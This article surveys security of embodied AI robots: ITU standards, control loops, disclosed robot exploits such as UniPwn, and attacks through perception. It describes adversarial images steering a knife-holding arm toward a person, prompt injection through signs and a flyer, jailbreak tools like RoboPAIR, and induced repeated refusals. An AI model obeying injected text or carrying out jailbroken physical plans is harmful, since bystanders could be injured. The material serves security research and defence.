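# Security requirements and guidelines for embodied artificial intelligence systems

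## What is an embodied AI system, and why is its security different?

An embodied AI system is a physical machine that depends on an artificial intelligence (AI) model to perceive, decide and move, together with the software and services the machine needs to run. Examples include delivery robots, drones, self-driving cars and humanoid factory robots. Some standards bodies call these systems "physical AI". An intruder in one of these machines can steal or destroy data, as in an office computer, but may also be able to move the machine near people who don't know that anything is wrong.

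### The ITU definition

*Requirements and framework for embodied artificial intelligence systems* (2025) defines embodied AI as artificial intelligence in a physical body that "interacts autonomously with and adapts to the physical world". The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, approved this document on 14 December 2025 as F.748.66, its first general standard on embodied AI. ITU's telecommunication sector, ITU-T, calls its standards "Recommendations", and they are voluntary unless a state writes them into law.

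*What is embodied artificial intelligence and why it matters to ITU?* (Wei, 2025) presents the draft definition as it stood two months before approval. The definition begins with "Research, development, and implementation of artificial intelligence integrated into physical systems", which describes a field of work. Nobody can test a field of work for security, so a security standard is more useful if it applies to the system, meaning the machine and whatever it depends on.

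Wei's presentation contrasts embodied AI systems with chatbots and image-recognition programs, which take in and output data, and with conventional industrial robots, which follow explicit code in surroundings their programmers could predict. An embodied AI system turns sensor readings into movement and has to cope with objects and situations that nobody described to it beforehand. Wei's further claim that such systems learn by trial and error, like an infant, fits current products only in part. According to *rMuscle* (2026), well-known robot models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA draw on earlier training with web images and text, and a robot can run a finished model for months without learning anything further.

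### A hospital robot and its layers

A hypothetical example is a wheeled hospital delivery robot with one arm. It carries medicines and samples between the pharmacy and the wards at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and uses the arm to pick up and set down trays. Technicians set it up over Bluetooth, and in daily work it connects over Wi-Fi and 5G. Its AI model runs on an edge server, an on-site computer that does work the robot cannot do quickly enough itself. Software updates come from the manufacturer's cloud.

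The machine is fictional but plausible. In *Security and Privacy Aspects of Embodied AI and Robotics*, a presentation on ITU's work in this area, Rebstock and Caras give the example of Moxi, a real robot that navigates hospitals and does jobs away from patients.

F.748.66 has a framework of three layers: basic, functional and application. Judging by their names, the robot's motors, cameras and computers belong to the basic layer, its ability to find a route or grip a tray to the functional layer, and the nurses' delivery service to the application layer. The Recommendation's table of contents also lists requirements for perception, decision-making, execution, interaction and learning capabilities, but none of the main clauses has a heading on security. ITU's security experts are drafting a separate text on security, X.sg-eAI, titled *Security requirements and guidelines for embodied artificial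 intelligence systems* (2025).

For tracing an attack, a finer division is more useful. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI, distinguish four layers:

- the physical layer of sensors, motors and power supply;
- the system layer, with the operating system and the software that carries messages between parts;
- the decision layer, where the AI model sits;
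- the cloud, edge and data layer, which includes updates and training data.

This is one possible scheme among several. Its advantage is that it also identifies the connections between layers, where a fault or an attack can cross from one part of the machine to another. The hospital robot's AI model belongs to the decision layer by function but to the edge layer by location, so a radio link connects it to the rest of the decision layer.

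### Embodied, embedded and agentic

Study Group 17, the ITU-T group responsible for security, has used its own draft definitions, which Rebstock and Caras reproduce. *Embodied* AI is an AI system in a physical entity that can perceive, reason and act in the physical environment. *Embedded* AI is a function inside a device that processes data locally, "without reliance on external computing resources". *Agentic* AI plans and carries out tasks on its own to pursue objectives set by humans.

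The categories overlap. The hospital robot is embodied, and it is also agentic if it works out for itself how to complete a round of deliveries. Its main model is not embedded, because it runs on the edge server, but a small person-detector inside the camera would be. ITU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) security*, which describes Study Group 17's current work on AI, associates embodied AI with physical-world risks and embedded AI with scarce computing resources, which call for lightweight security. A robot with an embedded model can have both problems.

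The definitions are also still changing. ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) defines an AI agent as "an autonomous software entity" that interprets goals and acts on them, often by calling on tools or other agents. Under this newer wording, only a robot's planning software could count as agentic, whereas the whole robot could under the earlier draft. A manufacturer might therefore have to consult one standard for the planner and another for the rest of the machine. Rebstock and Caras's slides also use "embedded" in a second sense, for sensors throughout a hospital room. ITU's *Focus Group on Embodied Artificial Intelligence for Multimedia Technologies Terms of Reference* acknowledges that there is no global consensus on terminology, architecture or evaluation.

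### One cycle of operation

Suppose a nurse tells the hospital robot to take a tray from the counter. The cycle begins with the sensors. *Embodied AI and TSN Potentials* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a two-legged robot whose cameras deliver 30 images a second and whose joint sensors report joint positions 500 to 1,000 times a second. One high-definition colour camera produces about 1.4 gigabits per second before compression.

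Middleware, software that passes messages between a robot's parts, carries these readings to the programs that need them. A common choice is ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), in which one program publishes data on a named channel and others subscribe to it. The robot then sends compressed images, the nurse's instruction and its joint positions by radio to the edge server. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) reports on a real robot with this arrangement, in which the server runs the model, the robot runs the control loop, and communication between them typically takes 10 to 15 milliseconds.

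The server runs a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and instructions in words and outputs robot movements. According to *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one part of the model, a vision-language model, first encodes the images and words, and a second network, the action expert, then works out the movements. In many recent models, the action expert starts from random noise and refines it over several passes into a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. Typical models need 5 to 10 passes and produce 10 to 50 actions at a time, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026). Each action is a set of numbers, such as a position, speed or turning force for every joint of the arm.

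The chunk travels back to the robot, where a controller converts it into motor commands. *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026) reports that most VLA models produce 3 to 10 outputs a second, while industrial robot controllers need 500 or more inputs a second. Even at 10 outputs a second, the controller needs at least 50 inputs for each model output, and action chunks help make up the difference. Internal cables carry the commands to the motors, the arm moves, the sensors register its new position, and the cycle repeats.

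### Why milliseconds matter

A robot that works in this way always acts on a slightly old picture of the world. Wen and colleagues give a formula for how old. Let *H* be the number of actions the robot executes from each chunk, and *L* the model's delay, counted in control steps. The average age of the information behind an action is then

(*H* − 1)/2 + *L* steps.

With five actions per chunk, 50-millisecond steps and a 100-millisecond delay (*L* = 2), the result is four steps, or 200 milliseconds. If the hospital robot keeps rolling while it waits for the model, it travels 30 centimetres in that time.

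The table shows how far the hospital robot would travel during other typical intervals. The last row comes from a workshop described in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, where industry participants reported long delays when a person steers a robot from another continent.

| Interval | Length | Distance at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Between two joint-sensor readings (Wang and colleagues) | 1–2 ms | 1.5–3 mm |
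| Communication with the model's server (*Acting While Understanding*) | 10–15 ms | about 2 cm |
| Between two camera images (Wang and colleagues) | 33 ms | 5 cm |
| One run of π0, a VLA model (*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*) | up to 100 ms | up to 15 cm |
| Between two runs of π0 (same source) | 500 ms | 75 cm |
| Remote operation across continents (ITU) | up to 2–3 s | up to 3–4.5 m |

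Wen and colleagues tested how delays in the model affect simulated robot arms handling objects that moved at 0.1 metres per second. A delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. Tasks that require precision suffered from outdated images, and tasks that require continuous motion suffered when the arm paused to wait for the model. These results measure task failures, not injuries, but they mean that an attacker can degrade a robot's performance just by slowing the traffic between it and its server, without reading or altering any of it.

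Delay also constrains the defence. Rebstock and Caras warn that robots have only milliseconds between perception and action, which leaves little time to detect and filter bad data. This applies to the fast loop between controller and motors. The slower loop through the AI model allows tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so the system has more time to check a whole action chunk than to check each motor command. But *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) notes that a robot which executes more actions from each chunk moves more smoothly but reacts less promptly to changes around it. If one false image leads to a bad chunk, the robot may carry out several bad movements before a new chunk replaces it.

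### Security, safety and injury

Security is protection against deliberate attack, and safety is protection against injury. Feng and colleagues point out that Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both. They say the two are traditionally distinguished by cause, with random faults and accidents falling under safety and hostile acts under security. The distinction is less clear in a robot, because an attack and an accident can cause the same collision. For example, lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may misjudge an obstacle because an attacker has aimed a laser at the sensor or because of an unlucky reflection.

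Engineers have to guard against random faults and attacks in different ways. If two sensors fail independently, an engineer can estimate how rarely both will fail at once and base a safety argument on that estimate. But an intruder who controls the messages from both sensors can make them fail together at a chosen moment. A robot can therefore pass every test for random faults and still be dangerous under attack. Security measures such as encryption, in turn, don't prevent mechanical faults such as a worn brake.

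Feng and colleagues prefer one broad definition of safety that covers both faults and attacks, which suits their aim of tracing harm across the layers of a machine. But a test laboratory has to know whether to simulate a broken sensor or an intruder, so for testing it is better to use "safety" for faults and "security" for attacks.

An attack can injure someone because there are few steps between the data the system receives and the physical force it applies. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another survey, lists unsafe perception, flawed reasoning, erroneous planning and unsafe interaction as routes to accidents and physical harm. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the motors, since an error at an earlier stage can reach them as a well-formed command. ITU's stated reason for drafting X.sg-eAI is also that security threats "may directly cause physical damage or personal injury".

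Chatbot-style filters offer limited help in securing embodied AI systems. Feng and colleagues observe that text-based checks alone do not verify whether a movement respects the limits of the machine and its surroundings. An instruction with no harmful words can still produce a dangerous action. For example, a robot told to "put the tray on the bed" could hurt a patient whose legs are in the way.

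Physical actions are also often hard to undo. ITU's workshop report lists irreversible consequences among the main differences between embodied and traditional AI, and contrasts them with digital outputs, which it calls reversible. That contrast is somewhat overstated, because a leaked medical record cannot be recalled, and the same report warns that robots and their telecom interfaces can be "data leaky" and hackable. Many robot actions are also easy to reverse, such as delivering a tray to the wrong ward. Feng and colleagues say, more cautiously, that physical actions are "typically" irreversible. After an attack on an office network, staff can often restore files from a backup. The hospital's staff can restore the robot's software the same way, but they cannot undo a hip injury to a patient it knocked over. Measures that limit speed and force before anything goes wrong therefore matter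 more than they would in an office.

### Requirements and guidelines

A standard can address these risks with requirements and guidelines, and the title of X.sg-eAI includes both. A security requirement is a condition that a product must meet and that someone can check. A security guideline is optional advice on how to meet a requirement or reduce a risk.

Standards writers signal the difference with fixed key words. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, uses "must" for an absolute requirement and "should" for a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reasons after weighing the consequences. ITU adopted these terms for its draft X.1222, reasoning that the standard's users already understand them well. The international bodies ISO and IEC write "shall" where the IETF writes "must". *Keyword Guidelines for OASIS Specifications and Standards*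 (Durusau and Knight, 2021) provides a table for converting one set of terms into the other.

For the hospital robot, a requirement might read: "The robot shall reject any software update that lacks a valid signature from the maker." A tester can check this by sending the robot an unsigned update. A guideline might read: "The maker should keep its signing keys on a computer with no internet connection." "The robot shall be secure against attack" uses "shall" but fails as a requirement, because no test could determine whether a robot meets it.

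ITU Recommendations are voluntary, although ITU's guide for authors refers to the "mandatory provisions" they contain. A manufacturer must meet these provisions only if it claims to comply with the Recommendation, or if a law or a hospital's purchasing contract requires compliance.

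## How do attackers get into a connected robot?

The best-documented break-ins to robots exploit ordinary software, not the AI model. An intruder might reach the hospital robot through the Bluetooth link technicians use to set it up, its middleware, a companion phone app, or the hospital's account with the manufacturer. An intruder could also use the update channel, parts the manufacturer buys from other companies, or the sockets on the robot's case. All of these are part of the robot's attack surface, the points where an attacker can send data to a system, take data from it, or alter the system itself.

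How serious a flaw is depends largely on where an attacker has to be to exploit it and what access they gain. Some attacks work from anywhere on the internet. Others work only from the same local network, from within Bluetooth range (typically tens of metres) or with physical access to the robot. The highest level of access on a computer is "root", which gives unlimited control of the operating system. An attacker with root access can read every file, switch on the cameras and replace any program. They can also move the robot if the same computer controls its legs or wheels. Public catalogues list known flaws under CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, usually with a severity score out of 10.

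### Setup over Bluetooth

A new robot does not have its owner's Wi-Fi password, so many robots receive it from a phone over Bluetooth. The robot has to accept this message from a device it has never connected to, so it needs a way to distinguish the owner's phone from a passer-by's.

On 20 September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw they called UniPwn in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, anyone within Bluetooth range could gain root access. The researchers called the flaw "wormable" because an infected robot could look for others nearby and infect them without human help.

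Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) traces UniPwn to three main failings. Unitree had written fixed encryption keys into the software, so anyone who extracted a key could send messages the robots accepted as genuine. The secret a phone had to present was a single fixed word. The robots also passed text from the setup message to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker could hide a command in a Wi-Fi setting.

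Eleven months later, on 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, a different way to attack the G1 through its Wi-Fi setup. It targeted the G1 EDU, the edition for universities and developers, which Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) prices at $20,000. The attack worked on versions of the robot's firmware (its built-in software) up to 1.5.2. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function. The robot accepted setup messages from anyone nearby, without Bluetooth pairing or a password. Errors in the program that handled those messages then let the attacker run commands as root.

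Part of the failing was in Unitree's cloud, where a service would give a robot's secret key to any logged-in Unitree user without checking who owned the robot (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, 2026). The attacker still needed a Unitree account, so "without a password" seems to mean without the owner's password. The attack gave control of the computer that runs the G1's movement, cameras and speakers. Laflamme calls this attack wormable too, although he tested it only between two robots in one room.

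*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a study by Huang and colleagues, reports similar problems in the Go2. It lists ten flaws in the robot and the services around it, which it calls the "Ten Deadly Sins". Several affect setup, during which an attacker could eavesdrop, steal credentials, replay recorded messages, or intercept and alter messages between the phone and the robot. One concerns the language model, whose safeguards worked less well in some languages than in others. Most of the other nine are familiar security flaws that are also found in cheap webcams.

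### Middleware and the local network

In ROS 2, programs usually exchange messages through DDS (Data Distribution Service), a messaging standard that lets programs on a network find each other automatically. DDS's security features are optional. If a maker leaves them off, any computer that joins the robot's network can read the messages and send its own, and the motors' controller cannot distinguish a forged command from a real one.

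The Go2 had this flaw. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes seven days that two researchers spent working on the robot. According to *CVE-2026-27509*, a record from Croatia's national computer emergency team (CERT.hr), the flaw affected firmware V1.1.7 to V1.1.9, and also V1.1.11 on the EDU edition. An attacker on the same network could plant a program that survived a restart and ran as root when the robot's rightful operator pressed a button on the remote control.

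UniBLEed also includes a network route that does not depend on Bluetooth. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes three weaknesses that together let anyone on the G1's local network gain root access: a gateway to the middleware with no login, a fixed encryption key that every program on the robot could read, and an upload function that could write files outside their intended folder. The upload function belongs to the robot's chat service, so an AI feature had widened the attack surface by adding another program that accepts files from untrusted sources. This route scores 8.7 for severity, while VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives the Bluetooth route 7.7 and rates it as more complex to carry out. Press coverage was nevertheless mostly about the Bluetooth route.

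Exposed middleware is an old problem. In June 2020 the Spanish company Alias Robotics recorded flaws in the self-driving carts of Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), which are closely related to the hospital robot. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) describes middleware that was reachable through every network connection the cart had, including poorly secured Wi-Fi and open wired sockets. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270* describes default passwords for the carts' control dashboard. MiR had printed them in its user guides, so even a beginner could take over a cart through the screens its operators used. Alias Robotics confirmed the password flaw on the MiR100 and MiR200, and MiR thought three later models might also have it.

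The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that the US company Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams, and it costs far more than Go2. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory of 27 July, covers three high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that one flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its control page without logging in, watch its cameras, steer it and send commands, including the emergency stop. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026) covers a second flaw. Because the robot and its controller did not verify each other's messages, an attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and keep the operator from regaining control.

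All these attacks assume that the intruder is already on the local network. Getting onto it is hard in a hospital with well-separated networks, but much easier where the robot shares Wi-Fi with visitors. Some robots lack even this protection. Chen, Der and colleagues scanned all IPv4 internet addresses for robots running ROS and found systems that anyone online could reach.

### Companion apps and maker accounts

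Many robots treat the owner's phone as a trusted part of the system. The Android app for Unitree's Go2 lets users assemble simple programs from blocks and stores them on the phone. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27510* records that the robot, with firmware up to 1.1.11, ran these programs as root without checking whether anyone had altered them. An attacker with access to the phone could therefore alter a program to gain control of the robot. Huang's team found another weakness in the same app, a relay on the phone that accepted commands from any other app installed there.

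Apps can also expose credentials. Akaoma's *ghostrobotics CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* lists an October 2025 flaw in an earlier Vision 60 app, version 0.27.2, which contained the credentials for the robot's Wi-Fi and remote login. Encryption did not adequately protect them. Researchers found them by examining the app, and anyone with a copy could potentially do the same.

Attackers can also use an account with the manufacturer to take ownership of a robot, because the manufacturer's cloud determines who owns it. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* describes weak checks on the Go2 both when a robot is registered and when its registration ends. Attackers could register a new or freshly reset robot as their own, and they could replay the messages that end a registration to take a robot away from its legitimate owner. A second-hand or repaired robot is vulnerable until its new owner registers it.

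Account flaws can expose far more machines than Bluetooth flaws. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 found that Shark robot vacuums each carried a digital certificate, a kind of electronic identity card, for Amazon's cloud. The certificates' permissions were so broad that someone using one vacuum's certificate could send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that tokay0 tested this on two vacuums of his own and obtained remote control of the second, along with its stored map, its Wi-Fi password and, on models with a camera, live video. In 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of those vacuums sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He did not try to control them, so the figure indicates only how many an attacker might reach.

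### Updates, bought-in parts and physical ports

An update can replace any program on a robot, so an attacker who can forge one can control the robot as fully as its manufacturer can. Manufacturers can protect updates with encryption, which hides their contents, and with a digital signature, which proves who made them. A robot that checks only that an update decrypts properly will accept one made by anyone who has the encryption key.

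According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), attackers could obtain the key material that protects Unitree's updates and alter an update so that a robot would still accept it. The flaw appeared to affect every model the company sold on 26 February 2026. Nobody had publicly documented a way to insert an altered package into Unitree's update process, though an attacker who had already entered by another route might not need one.

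Manufacturers sometimes leave a way in so that their staff can make repairs or debug the software. Vulners, a search service for software flaws, lists a hidden, permanent remote-access function in version 2.3.9 of the software for Yarbo, a garden robot made by a US company. Because the function is hidden, owners are unlikely to know about it or be able to switch it off.

Attackers can exploit flaws in components that a robot maker buys from other companies, including components that protect people. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) concerns a safety controller from SICK, a German company whose sensors and controllers many machine makers use. The robot maker had not changed the controller's default credentials, and the password was in the manual. An intruder could use these credentials to disable safety features.

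Software can spread a flaw across a product range in the same way. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the main record for UniPwn, traces the firmware of all Unitree models to one codebase, MIT Cheetah, which began as software for a university research robot. Because the models share code, a single error in a Wi-Fi script could affect both a robot dog and a humanoid. One correction can also fix the whole range, if the maker issues it for every model.

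Physical ports include USB and network sockets and the small connectors on circuit boards that engineers use for debugging. Someone who can open the case can often copy the robot's memory. This puts even a robot in a busy hospital at risk, because an attacker can buy another one, extract its keys and use them against every robot that shares them. The Shark certificate and the fixed UniPwn keys were both shared in this way, so access to one machine allowed wireless or remote access to others.

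### What the G1 sends to outside servers

Data can also leave a robot with no intruder involved. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that a G1 sent sensor readings and the status of its programs to two outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying the operator. They regard this as a breach of Articles 6 and 13 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which require a legal basis for processing personal data and require the organisation that collects it to inform the people concerned.

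*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a longer study of the G1, reports that the servers are in China. The connections opened within seconds of start-up and stayed open while the robot ran. One of the programs involved also managed software updates and received commands, so the channel carried traffic both ways. An operator who blocks the outgoing data may therefore also lose updates.

The study's description of the G1 as a mobile surveillance system is stronger than its account of the data supports. The researchers say a packet they captured on 9 September 2025 contained the robot's physical state, surroundings and operating status. That sounds more like a status report than a video feed. Still, a report every five minutes can reveal when a robot is working and what condition it is in, which a hospital or an army base might want to keep private.

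Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells security for robots. He and his co-authors also installed an AI hacking agent on the G1 and had it prepare an attack on Unitree's cloud, to show that a robot can serve as a base inside someone's network. Their paper then recommends defences built on the same type of agent, which Alias Robotics develops. However, they considered the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, a finding that is less helpful to the company's business.

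### Have the makers fixed these flaws?

Unitree's handling of reports seems to have improved between UniPwn and UniBLEed. Hackaday discussed the 2025 UniPwn release as an example of what researchers may do when private reports to a manufacturer fail. According to Particle.news' *Researchers Expose UniPwn Flaws Letting Hackers Seize Unitree Robots and Spread Infections*, Unitree said at the time that most fixes were complete and updates would follow soon. In 2026, Laflamme praised Unitree's security team for its quick response and received $6,700 in rewards for his work.

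When The Hacker News published *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) on 28 August, a day after Laflamme's disclosure, owners had no accessible guidance from Unitree naming a firmware version that fixed either flaw. Laflamme says Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The table gives the latest reported status of each case where one is known.

| Case | Affected product | Attacker's position | Reported state of the fix |
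|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1 | Bluetooth range | Unitree said in 2025 that most fixes were complete (Particle.news) |
| UniBLEed, Bluetooth route | Unitree G1 EDU, firmware up to 1.5.2 | Bluetooth range | Ownership check added to the cloud in July 2026; firmware 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it (Modern Robotics & A.I.) |
| UniBLEed, network route | Unitree G1 EDU, firmware up to 1.5.2 | Same local network | No fixed version confirmed on 28 August 2026 (The Hacker News) |
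| Vision 60 flaws | Controller app 5.5.0 | Robot's Wi-Fi or local network | No solution reported (Modern Robotics & A.I.) |
| Shark certificates | Connected robot vacuums | Internet | Fixed in the cloud by 20 July 2026 (Modern Robotics & A.I.) |

SharkNinja, the maker of Shark vacuums, fixed its flaw for every customer at once, without any action by the owners. A firmware fix, however, protects only the robots that install it. A hospital may postpone an update because it has to test the robot again afterwards, so the robot can remain vulnerable long after the manufacturer has released the fix.

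### How many flaws can attackers use from a distance?

In a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them, 897 of 1,134 assessed records (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only eight require someone to touch the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably require some prior access to the machine's software, such as a user account. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened the database on 2 December 2026, and the security company VicOne helped build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported these figures from the first analysis, which used data up to 16 November.

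The 79.1% figure covers more than robots, since only 255 of the records, fewer than a quarter, are specific to them. Of these, 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 robot records (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. Some manufacturers repair flaws without announcing it, so a flaw without a confirmed fix may already be repaired, but an owner has no way to tell. The group also judged that 81 of the robot flaws (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, and stressed that this was its own analysis and not a count of real attacks.

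VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* describes the Robotic Hacking Community as "vendor-neutral". But the group's organisers are the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory, according to its entry on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions. VicOne sells robot security, so it benefits if customers think robots are easy to attack. The counts rest on public records that others can check, so VicOne's interest is no reason to reject them, but the safety ratings involve more judgement.

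A larger problem is that the database includes only flaws that researchers have looked for and chosen to publish. Two people with modest savings can buy a Go2, but few people can buy a Vision 60 or take apart a surgical robot, so Unitree's products dominate the research. A long list of flaws in one brand may therefore reflect poor engineering or closer examination. The Vision 60 and MiR cases suggest that missing logins are not unique to Unitree. Established industrial manufacturers have security flaws too. Vulners lists one with a score of 9.8 in PolyScope, the control software for Universal Robots' factory arms, in versions before 5.21.1. These cases show that such flaws occur across the industry, but not what share of all robots have them.

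Known criminal attacks on robots are much rarer than demonstrations. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used in real attacks. In August 2026, the list did not include the Bluetooth flaw in UniBLEed, according to CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026). Radical Notion's *open_robotics Vulnerabilities* counts eight flaws since 2024 in products of Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS. Working attack code is public for all eight, but none is on the agency's list. For UniPwn, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) records only a proof of concept. It rates the attack as not automatable, which seems inconsistent with the researchers' description of a worm.

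Few attacks are known, perhaps because criminals can earn more from office networks. Attacks may also go unnoticed, because few owners inspect a robot's logs, and a nurse who finds a delivery robot stopped in a corridor will probably assume it has broken down.

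## Can a robot be attacked through what it sees and hears?

Yes, in experiments attackers have made robot arms drop objects, carry out actions the attackers chose and move a knife towards a person by altering the images, words or training data that the robots' AI models relied on. Some of these attacks don't require breaking into the robot's software. In those cases, the robot's programs all work as the manufacturer intended, but the model still produces a harmful movement.

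The four main kinds of attack differ in what the attacker has to know or control.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | How the error reaches the motors |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Control of an image, sound or object the robot senses, and usually detailed knowledge of the model | The model misjudges the scene and outputs a wrong movement |
| Prompt injection | A place to put words where the robot will read or hear them | The model takes the words for an instruction and acts on them |
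| Jailbreak | Permission to instruct the robot, or someone else's account | The model turns a request it should refuse into a plan of movement |
| Backdoor | Influence over the training data or the model file, and later a way to present the trigger | The model has learned to produce a harmful movement when the trigger appears |

### Altered images

In the standard description of an adversarial input, an attacker adds a change δ to a normal input *x* and gives the model *x* + δ. The attacker keeps δ below a limit ε so that people don't notice it. A printed patch can be easy to notice, but it covers only a small part of the camera's view.

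A robot is harder to fool than a program that labels photographs. An attacker only has to make the program give one wrong label, whereas a robot acts on a stream of images, no single image has a correct answer attached, and every movement changes what the camera sees next.

*ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could make a robot break a safety rule, which is worse than making it fail at its task. The researchers based three rules on ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that share a workspace with people. A robot with a dangerous tool must keep a minimum distance from people, the arm and whatever it carries must stay below a speed limit, and the robot must not touch forbidden objects. The researchers built three simulated scenarios for each rule, including cutting an apple with a knife and pouring wine, and generated 2,400 sequences of images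 paired with movements.

The team used about 240 sequences per scenario to train a second model, the "attack leader", which chose the direction to push the arm at each moment. A standard method then calculated the image changes that would push the robot's own model toward that movement. The team tested this on 20 more sequences per scenario with two robot models, ACT and Baku.

The attack broke the safety rule in slightly more than half of the runs, but rates for individual tasks ranged from 10% to 100%. The paper's text gives 52% for the distance rule, 67% for the speed rule and 50% for the collision rule. Its task-by-task results average 72%, 52% and 50%, so either the text or the task results must be wrong for the distance and speed rules. The samples are also small, and with 20 runs, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 27% to 73%.

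Attacks succeeded more often when they were aimed. In one comparison, pushing the arm in random directions succeeded 10% of the time, pushing it in a fixed direction towards the person 30%, and following the attack leader 50%. The attack leader did poorly on tasks it hadn't been trained on, so an attacker would have to prepare for each job the robot does.

The attacks also relied on altering images between the camera and the model, and on full knowledge of the model's internals. When the team prepared the attack on a substitute model instead, the success rate against ACT fell from 50% to 10%. Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could alter images inside a third-party camera, in the robot's memory or on public Wi-Fi, but each of these routes depends on an ordinary security flaw.

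The team tested the attack on a real robot, a UR3 arm on a mobile base. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned the knife towards a nearby person and approached, and nothing in the robot stopped these movements. However, because the team had applied the attack to recorded sequences and replayed them on the arm, the trials do not show how often it would work live, with new images arriving after every movement.

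### Signs, voices and forbidden requests

Prompt injection can succeed even when a robot's camera and text recognition work perfectly, because the robot treats a sign as if it came from its user. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to 15 August 2026, describes this as a problem of authority. A filter for malicious text won't solve it, because the text may be harmless in itself. A wall sign that reads "Turn left" is reasonable, for example, but it should not override a nurse's instruction to turn right.

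UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) reports on a study led by Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie, which found that misleading text in an autonomous system's surroundings can take over its decisions. For a simpler public demonstration in Taiwan, the robot security company VicOne trained a robot dog to make a heart shape when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to adopt a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. According to iThome's June 2026 news report *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, staff then put a flyer with bold text about combat readiness in front of the woman's picture, and the dog threw a punch.

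The demonstration is vivid but weak evidence. VicOne had trained the model itself, and iThome gives no success rate. The flyer also overlapped the picture, so the dog might have reacted to the change in the image rather than the words. A trial with an ordinary flyer would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Speech raises the same question of authority, because a robot that obeys voice commands has to know who is speaking. An attacker can also exploit a robot's caution. Liu and colleagues describe an attack that uses safety-related triggers to make a robot controlled by a language model repeatedly refuse or stop, and other researchers tested the attack on a real robot with audio. In a hospital, a hidden loudspeaker repeatedly announcing a danger ahead might strand a delivery robot in a corridor. But if the robot ignored such warnings, it might also ignore a real one.

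In a jailbreak, the attacker is the one giving the robot its instructions, and words them so that the model's safeguards fail. For a chatbot, the attack succeeds once the model produces the forbidden text. A robot has to accept the request, turn it into a plan and be physically able to carry the plan out. The arm may be too short, the robot may lack the skill, or a collision limit may stop it. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend two separate success rates:

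- planning rate = plans that meet the attacker's goal ÷ all tasks tried
- execution rate = tasks that end in the state the attacker wanted ÷ all tasks tried

If 80 of 100 jailbreaks produce a harmful plan and 40 end in harm, a study that reports only the first figure overstates the physical danger by a factor of two. A study can also understate the danger if testers read only the robot's replies, because they could miss a harmful movement. The survey cites BadRobot, a 2024 study, for a mismatch between what a model refuses in words and what the robot then does. RoboPAIR automates the search for effective jailbreak wording, and its developers used it to induce unsafe behaviour in both simulated and real robots.

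### Backdoors planted in training

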